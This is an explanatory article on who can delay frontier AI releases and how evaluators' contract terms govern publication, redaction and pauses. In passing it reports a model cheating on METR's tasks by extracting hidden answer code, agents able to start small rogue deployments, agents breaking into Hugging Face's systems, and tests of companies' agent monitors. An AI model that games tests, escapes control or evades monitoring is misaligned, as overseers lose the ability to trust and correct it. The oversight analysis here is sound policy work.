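# Who should have authority to delay frontier AI releases, and how evaluators' powers to publish and to require a pause are designed

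## What does it mean to delay an AI release, and what powers can an outsider have?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Releasing it means making it available outside the company that built it, whether to selected users, to the public, or as files that anyone can download. Delaying the release means postponing it to a set date or until the developer meets a stated condition. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, but they often let an evaluator examine it first. An evaluator is a person or body that tests models or examines developers' safety practices. Some are nonprofits, some are companies, and two are government bodies: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An evaluator that finds a danger can usually tell the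 developer. Very few people outside the company can make it delay a release, and whether more of them should be able to is disputed.

### From training to download

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, went through most of the stages relevant to delaying a release, and the company gave dates for them. In the first stage, training, the developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. It then trains the model further to behave as an assistant, saving and testing snapshots along the way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's public report on the model's abilities and tests, early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to get some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's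 own infrastructure.

Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. This stage is internal deployment, which Apollo Research, an evaluator, defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The public first heard of the model six weeks later. During those six weeks, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company then chose limited access, allowing a small number of partners that maintain important software to use the model for cybersecurity only. Anthropic noted that its safety policy had not required this restriction.

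Anthropic made a model this capable generally available in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the two are forms of a single new set of weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects; in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers those requests instead. It released Mythos 5, with the relevant filters lifted, only to vetted partners. A developer can therefore release one form of a model while holding back another, so an order to delay "the release" has to specify which form it covers.

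The last stage is to publish the weights for download, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw them or keep its filters switched on. Some earlier steps are easier to undo. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the US nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), notes that a company can end misuse by its customers by taking a model offline, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But someone can steal the weights as soon as training finishes, even if the model is never released.

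The developer made the decision at each of these steps. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and decide what follows for deployment. The decision is then reported to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold partial control over the board. Both must approve in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

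### What an evaluator does before launch

Much of the work consists of capability tests, which measure what a model can do. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR then tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours, beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure, and drew instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI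 research. A rule that tied a delay to this test score alone would have been hard to apply, because the result depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating.

Safeguard tests instead check whether a determined user can get past the filters and refusals that the developer has added. UK AISI measured the hacking ability of Anthropic's June models and separately tested their safeguards. A release decision should consider both results, because a dangerous ability poses more risk when users can easily get past the filter meant to block it.

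An evaluator may also review the developer's own risk report, checking its argument and evidence without necessarily running new tests. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work inside the company. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a 3 March revision, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

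Evaluators tend to have little time before a release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research said the usual notice before a public release is 10 to 14 days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

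### Testing a model and auditing a company

None of these tests can establish whether the company secures its weights properly or monitors what its models do internally. To find that out, somebody has to examine the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a developer used in training, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation that runs it. A frontier AI audit combines the two. Outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper argues that testing a model in isolation can mislead, because risk also comes from hardware and from how the company makes decisions. It proposes four levels of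 assurance. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet do such an audit.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to an audit than to a launch test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could set up "rogue deployments", copies running outside the developer's control. It judged that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them robust. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both.

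Delaying a release can be a response to a bad test result, because the result concerns a particular model with a launch date. But weak monitoring inside a company is not tied to any launch, and holding back the next product would not improve it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and evaluators, therefore calls for outside evaluators to work inside the companies and assess training, oversight and safeguard practices as well as the models.

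### Seven powers and one finding

An outsider may have the power to see, advise, publish, trigger a duty to respond, delay, block and recall, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. A hypothetical case shows how these powers differ. A developer plans to launch a model on the 15th of the month. On the 1st, an evaluator finds that the model gives untrained people substantial help with a dangerous laboratory task. The developer's safety team reads the same transcripts and disagrees because it thinks a textbook would help as much.

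An evaluator that may only *see* cannot publish its findings or require a pause. The developer launches on the 15th and can offer less access next time. The quality of access also varies a good deal. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

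An evaluator who may *advise* takes the finding to the developer, who may strengthen the filters, run its own test or carry on. Advice sometimes works. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the developer chooses which advice to take, and outsiders may never learn what it rejected. METR had roughly this level of power when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's review of the text did not change METR's conclusions, but the company had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

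A right to *publish* lets the evaluator show the finding to customers, journalists and lawmakers without the developer's approval. The developer can still launch on the 15th, publish a rebuttal and, under many agreements, ask for redactions. The right may have less effect if the evaluator publishes after the launch. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving them. On that schedule, a reviewer who received the invented finding on the 1st could publish two weeks after the launch. Those reviewers may criticise Anthropic's conduct as well as its reasoning, but they cannot delay a release.

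Under a *duty to respond*, set by contract or law, a developer that receives a serious finding must answer in writing, perhaps to its board or a regulator, and either fix the problem or explain why it will not. The developer in the example writes that the help is no better than a textbook's, signs the statement and launches with little or no delay. But it has put its reasons on record before anyone knows whether they are right, which could embarrass it later if they prove wrong.

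Only a power to *delay* lets an outsider change the release date. The holder might set the launch for the 15th of the following month, or postpone it until a retest shows that new filters work. The developer can make the fix, argue its case, or appeal if the rules allow it. If the delay has a fixed end, the developer can also wait and then launch the model unchanged. When the delay instead lasts until the developer meets a condition, much depends on who judges whether it has done so.

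To *block* a release is to refuse it with no date set. The developer must then persuade whoever blocked it to change their mind, win an appeal or give up on that version of the model. A delay can become a block without anyone deciding that it should, if nobody knows how to meet the condition for ending it. A veto is the power to delay or block a release against the developer's wishes. The evaluator need not hold this power, since a regulator could hold it and rely on the evaluator's findings as evidence.

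To *recall* a model is to withdraw it after release. If the developer launches on the 15th and the order arrives on the 20th, it can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, offer customers an older one and contest the order afterwards, but it cannot undo the five days of use. In a similar case, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the date of their system card, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. If Anthropic had published the weights, a recall would have removed only the copies under its control.

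A *pause* is broader than any of these because it can stop training or internal deployment, as well as release, until the developer meets a condition. In the example, if only the launch is delayed, the company can keep using the model internally, and staff can still get the dangerous help. A pause on internal deployment would prevent that, but thieves could still try to steal the weights in either case.

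These powers are only roughly ordered by strength. A damning front-page report could hurt a company more than a ten-day delay, and a developer that expects a veto may fix problems on advice alone.

### Why the question became urgent

Outside testing began as a voluntary arrangement. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of government AI safety institutes to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, hosted by Britain. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, but they set the thresholds themselves. METR became an independent nonprofit in December 2023. It tested models without pay, partly to try out such arrangements, and acknowledged that it did not yet have formal commitments on access.

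In 2026 more came to depend on developers voluntarily giving outside evaluators access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, and that the heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent evaluation. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, with a right to publish, to confirm that it had slowed down. Nearly 30 countries backed a call for independent evaluations. At the White House, six companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR found no law that required developers to let outside evaluators in.

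## Which terms decide what an evaluator may publish?

Since no law requires developers to give outside evaluators access, an evaluator can publish only what its contract with the developer allows. The usual starting point is a non-disclosure agreement, a promise to keep secret whatever the company shares. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes contract language that can bar AI testing firms from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies ask much the same of their other contractors, but those contractors seldom have a reason to address the public. Evaluators often do, so they have to negotiate exceptions. The two sides must agree on who approves the report, what the developer may cut from it, how long the developer has to request cuts, and who settles disagreements. They must also agree on whether the evaluator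 may tell readers what the developer cut and what it refused to show.

### Promises and negotiations

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, and says they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The comparison supports the access better than the right to publish, because bank supervisors answer to a regulator and mostly report to it in confidence. OpenAI soon agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access.

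Agreeing on contracts was harder. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that outsiders working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

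Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters relied on unnamed people, and positions were shifting within days, so it is hard to tell how much control either company insisted on. But neither denied wanting to remove material.

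### Who approves the report

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The same day, Reuters described the three tiers of evaluators that the company is building. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can publicly dispute them. The third tier combines similar publication rights with employee-like access, and METR is its only member so far.

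Six METR staff now have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Even METR has no access to customers' data, communications protected by legal privilege, or details of the models' architecture (the design of their networks).

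Anthropic requires new evaluators to get its approval before publishing because they are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship with the company. A newcomer may well misread a test result, but a right to comment before publication would be enough to correct the mistake. A right to approve would also let Anthropic suppress a correct result, even without formally refusing, by answering after the launch. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier also has a reason to be less critical in its first report. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

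OpenAI's older arrangements gave it similar control. In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI wrote that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers, who can judge whether a passage gives away a secret, and from its communications staff, whose usual concern is how the company looks.

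The pilots that OpenAI announced in November give evaluators more freedom to publish. In one, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask the lab to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and the lab may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

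### What the developer may remove

An evaluator that needs no approval to publish can still lose most of its report if the redaction categories are broad. In October, Anthropic described its categories as narrow and defined in advance. Yet the opening notice of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company could redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment may have had different terms from those Anthropic announced. Either way, the category "non-public" barely limits redaction, because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

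Apollo Research, which will keep six people at OpenAI for four months, agreed to a different kind of limit. Under the terms quoted by the commentator TheZvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rules out openly self-serving requests but helps less when a passage is both confidential and embarrassing, which must happen often. Suppose Apollo finds that a reward used in training taught a model to hide its mistakes. The finding is evidence of a risk, but it also describes how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI could request a redaction on grounds of confidentiality when it mainly wants to keep the risk from being published, and Apollo would have trouble proving that.

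Some redactions are minor. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details and wording from a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. A reader can therefore infer little from the presence of redactions alone.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters more for anyone deciding whether to delay a release. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but it can publish only about models that OpenAI has already released. If it finds something alarming in an unreleased model, it can tell OpenAI but not the public. Customers and lawmakers would thus learn nothing from the pilot about a model in time to object to its release, nor would they learn about dangers that arise inside the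 company before any release.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for this, since an engineer's casual remark may be out of date or wrong, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm an awkward fact. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. TheZvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

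### Deadlines and disputes

A developer may want time before publication to check a draft for secrets and to fix the problem it describes. OpenAI's September principles provide for both, according to Constantin's summary in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also include periods for responsible disclosure, the security industry's term for telling a vendor about a flaw before telling the public.

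Setting these two periods separately makes sense. Checking a report for secrets might take a week, while correcting a fault in how a company trains its models could take months. If one open-ended period covers both, the developer can postpone a report about a fault it has no plan to correct. Even a short check for secrets can delay publication until after the launch if the evaluator received the model shortly before launch.

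A deadline also needs a default rule for when the developer does not answer. If silence counts as consent, the evaluator can publish when the time runs out, but if the evaluator must still wait for an answer, the deadline has little force.

Disputes about redactions at OpenAI stay within the organisation. Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or approach the committee directly. The committee's independence from the managers who asked for the redaction has some value, but its members still have to consider OpenAI's interests.

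Anthropic instead lets evaluators in its upper two tiers say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, as long as they do not reveal the redacted content. Readers cannot check whether the evaluator or the company is right. They will probably take a complaint seriously only if it comes from an evaluator they trust and that seldom complains.

### Telling readers what is missing

An evaluator with no right to mention redactions could end up publishing a report that looks complete and reassuring because the worrying part was removed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as essential to the pilot.

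Rights to disclose redactions differ in how much they let an evaluator say. Some may let the evaluator state only that the developer removed something. Readers learn more if the evaluator can also say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR had the right to disclose both in its November assessment of Anthropic, and it added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were still hard to describe without revealing the secret. In an earlier review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) tried to mark each place where a conclusion drew on non-public evidence.

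Limits on access should be treated the same way, because an evaluator cannot write about a document it never saw. Transluce will report what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee told Apollo, and explain how that limits its findings.

Readers can't tell from a contract's terms what an evaluator will choose to leave out. OpenAI redacted non-public information from a report by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into that company's systems. The two nonprofits also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But according to Reuters, they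 acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. Most evaluators probably feel the same pressure as long as companies can decline to invite them back.

### What evaluators have asked for

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September sets out the terms that evaluators want. Evaluators would have full editorial control, and a developer could ask for redactions only within a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also want evaluators to be open about their methods, their access and the terms of their work, and to be able to speak to a company's board without going through management. More than 200 researchers had signed by October.

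The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions, as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt more widely. METR and SecureBio are among its early users. Transluce will follow it when documenting the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so that readers can compare them with those of other evaluations. A common format makes poor terms easier to spot, though it cannot force a developer to grant better ones.

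On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR published what it calls a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that METR also wanted evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models to have, ideally, the code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would use. The forum's letter would restrict what a developer may remove, whereas METR's approach, at least in the November assessment, let the developer remove a great deal as long as the removals were disclosed.

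| Arrangement | Who approves the text | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may say about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic | Anything, by withholding approval | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second and third tiers | The evaluator | Narrow categories defined in advance, by Anthropic's description | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
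| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and missing attestations limit its conclusions |
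| Terms sought in the AI Evaluator Forum letter | The evaluator | Material in five protected areas, within a time limit | Its methods, its access and the terms of the evaluation |

As written, Anthropic's top tier comes close to what the letter's signatories want. The clearest gap is architecture, which Anthropic keeps from METR, while the signatories would withhold only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. OpenAI's pilots fall further short, mostly on access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment will cover less than METR had proposed, but says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.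 It started them voluntarily, as TheZvi points out, and chose credible partners.

The signatories also ask for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, often called a legal safe harbor, which prevents someone who meets stated conditions from being sued. One version is a contract clause in which the developer promises not to sue over a report that has been through the agreed redaction process. Another is a statute, which would bind every developer regardless of its contracts. Only a statute could reliably protect an evaluator that publishes a passage over the developer's objection, and legislators would first have to decide when the public's interest in a danger outweighs a trade secret. Transluce's summary of its terms with OpenAI mentions no safe harbor. Without one, an evaluator that thinks a redaction is unjustified can complain about it but would publish the passage at its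 own legal risk. Neither version would require the company to invite the evaluator back or keep it funded.

### Secrecy against evidence

Anthropic says it does not publish everything itself because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

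Secrecy is easiest to justify for customers' data. The letter's signatories accept it, and an evaluator can usually describe a failure without naming the customer whose files were involved. Details that help attackers, such as a method of getting past a model's filters, also deserve protection while the method still works. The evaluator can report that it got past the filters, how long that took and what the model then did, without explaining the method.

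Trade secrets cause most of the difficulty in deciding what an evaluator may publish. A company that has spent heavily on a better way to train models does not want the method made public. It also has a safety argument for withholding it, because if a faster training method is dangerous in one company's hands, publishing it would spread the danger to every competitor. Anthropic told METR that its redactions in November were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". But a report on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research consists largely of such information.

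Developers also worry that evaluators will leak what they learn. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes its use of codenames for unreleased models, even between people who both know which model they mean, and of separate copies of its code that only an evaluation's staff can open. Attackers did steal a METR key for public models earlier this year and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a reason to limit or guard what evaluators hold, but it has little bearing on what they publish, because redacting a report does not stop a thief from taking the evaluator's files.

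In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature. She says the claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks the useful thing for outsiders to do for now is to produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could form their own view on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluator's judgement.

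Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy them, which they rarely manage in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain far less than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. The public could also judge whether an evaluator was careless or overly friendly, because it would have to show its work. If evaluators published only their verdicts, readers couldn't tell whether a model was called safe after months of testing or after a single afternoon.

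The first of these benefits conflicts with the case for secrecy, because companies want to protect the same practices that rivals could copy. The seriousness of the conflict depends on the practice. If a rival learns how to monitor its agents better, the public gains and the first company loses little, but if it learns how to train a more capable model sooner, Anthropic's objection applies. A redaction category that covers methods for increasing capability would therefore be easier to defend than one that covers everything non-public, although some evidence, such as the effect of a training reward on a model's honesty, would concern both safety and capability.

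Cotra concedes that redactions and limited staff time rule out full transparency. The Hugging Face report described METR's methods but left out its prompts and code, yet she thinks a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can. If she is right, an evaluator can keep a company's secrets and still publish most of its evidence, at least about an incident that has already happened. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests this is harder when the evidence concerns how a company is building its next model.

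### Middle routes

An evaluator can give the full report to a few people who have authority over the developer and publish a redacted version for everyone else. Transluce will do this at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete findings, including any about internal-only models. The committee can then use this evidence to question management. But the public will not know what the committee read and may never learn whether it acted on the findings.

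A government regulator could receive the same unredacted copy. It would have no stake in the company's sales, and if it could also delay a release, it could act on evidence that the public never sees. Companies would want assurance that the regulator could keep their secrets, and the regulator would need staff able to understand them. The public would have to trust the regulator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the regulator is competent and willing to act.

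A neutral referee could instead decide what belongs in the public version. Both sides would agree on the referee in advance. The referee would read the disputed passage and rule within days on whether it fell into an agreed category. Under Anthropic's terms as announced, the evaluator can only complain, while at OpenAI the last named step is a committee of the board. A referee would give "narrow, predefined" categories some force, because the company would no longer judge its own request. The parties would have to find someone with enough technical knowledge and no ties to either side, and the developer would have to trust one more outsider with its secrets. Both sides would also have to agree on what the referee may consider. A passage can be a trade secret and still describe a danger that the public ought to know about, and a referee who may rule only on trade secrecy would have to remove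 it.

Delayed disclosure comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a product usually tells the maker privately and publishes later. OpenAI follows this practice when it finds flaws in other companies' software, though its outbound disclosure policy doesn't commit it to a strict timetable. It may publish with the maker's permission, or without it in several cases, such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, when the maker has not acted with appropriate diligence, or when disclosure is essential to protect the public interest. Evaluators working inside OpenAI would gain a good deal from the same terms, because they could then publish a serious finding that the company had ignored.

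The practice transfers well to a gap in a model's filters, which the developer can close before anyone describes it. It transfers less well to a model's tendency to deceive, which may have no known fix, or to a training method, which stays valuable to rivals after the evaluator's concern is resolved. Training methods go out of date, so an evaluator might agree to withhold such details for a year or two before publishing them. That would help other researchers, but it would come far too late for a decision about the model being evaluated.

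For that decision, the contract could tie the evaluator's silence to the launch. The evaluator would keep a serious finding private while the developer worked on a fix and held the model back. If the developer chose to release the model without a fix, the evaluator could publish the finding at once, without details that would help an attacker. The developer would still decide when to release the model, but it could no longer launch before the public could learn of the problem.

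## What have evaluators changed when they could publish but not stop a release?

An evaluator that can publish still needs someone to act on its report. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues studied how often companies do so. They gathered 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and searched for public evidence that a company or a government had responded.

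### How often companies respond in public

The researchers narrowed the reports' 1,120 distinct findings to 211 adverse ones that were based on evidence and concerned a model or developer they could identify. All 211 described what could be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. This selection is fairly generous to the companies because it leaves out dangers that only the evaluators worried about.

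Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand. The researchers checked whether the company had responded to each of these with a specific and proportionate fix, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. A fix counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. The researchers found such fixes for 25 of the 179 findings and none for the other 154 (86%).

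Companies may have acted on some of the other 154 findings without crediting the evaluator. For example, if an evaluator reports that a model's filter misses dangerous requests in Welsh, the developer might retrain the filter and mention better safeguards in its next system card without naming the evaluator. Under the study's definition, that finding would have had no response, even though the developer fixed the fault. A company may not give credit because its own staff found the same flaw, or because its lawyers don't want to link a change to a hazard. The study may also overcount the evaluators' influence, because a company may have planned some of the 25 credited fixes before the evaluator published anything.

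The sample also leaves out findings that never became public. If UK AISI or CAISI found a problem, the developer fixed it before release and both sides kept the case confidential, the count would include neither. The study therefore cannot measure how much influence evaluators have. It does show how little outsiders can check, since a customer or lawmaker who reads a worrying evaluation usually cannot find out whether the company fixed the fault, judged it harmless or did nothing. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is little public evidence that developers respond consistently and in ways that others can verify.

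System cards, which accompany most launches, mainly record developers' tests of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of those evaluations themselves. The same outside evaluators test models for multiple developers, and developers fund some of these evaluators.

Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently under formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Even just requiring companies to answer in writing would clear up much of the doubt about the 154 findings, because companies would have to state which ones they had acted on and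 which they had rejected.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's 2026 work is easier to examine because METR usually describes what access it had, what was redacted and some of what happened afterwards. For its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

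METR wrote a private report for each of four companies, and each company chose which of its non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote a joint public report that none of the companies had the right to approve. It sent them a draft a week before publication, describing this as notice, and made minor edits after hearing their comments. This gave METR more independence than earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval.

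METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies' agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

To persuade companies to take part, METR let them withdraw silently, for any reason, until they had approved non-public information for the report. A company could therefore read METR's private findings, dislike them and leave without readers ever learning that it had taken part. Four named companies stayed, but any other developer may have refused, left after bad news or never been asked. The option to withdraw weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Weak monitoring at the companies that stayed would be worrying regardless of who left, but strong monitoring there would be less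 informative, because companies with weak monitoring may have withdrawn.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the same trade-off for evaluations inside companies. An exit clause could make developers more willing to take part, but it also lets them block publication of adverse findings. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a guarantee that developers cannot block them. METR's choice seems defensible for a first pilot, since stricter terms might have led to no report. It would be harder to defend now that four companies have been through the process and continued to work with METR.

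The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. Some supporting details were removed without any mark in the text.

METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stood by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim is normal editing, but leaving out comparisons may have reduced the report's influence. A customer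 choosing between two developers, or a board worried about falling behind its rivals on safety, would have learned most from a ranking. NPR describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided, and METR's account shows how this can shape a report even when no company can veto it.

The clearest consequence so far is that evaluators have gained more access. METR's *Progress Report*, written for its supporters, describes the findings at length but lists no change that a company made because of them. The pilot had drawn on METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR wrote that it hoped to run similar tests at other companies. According to METR's *Updates*, the test at OpenAI followed in October, with one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research.

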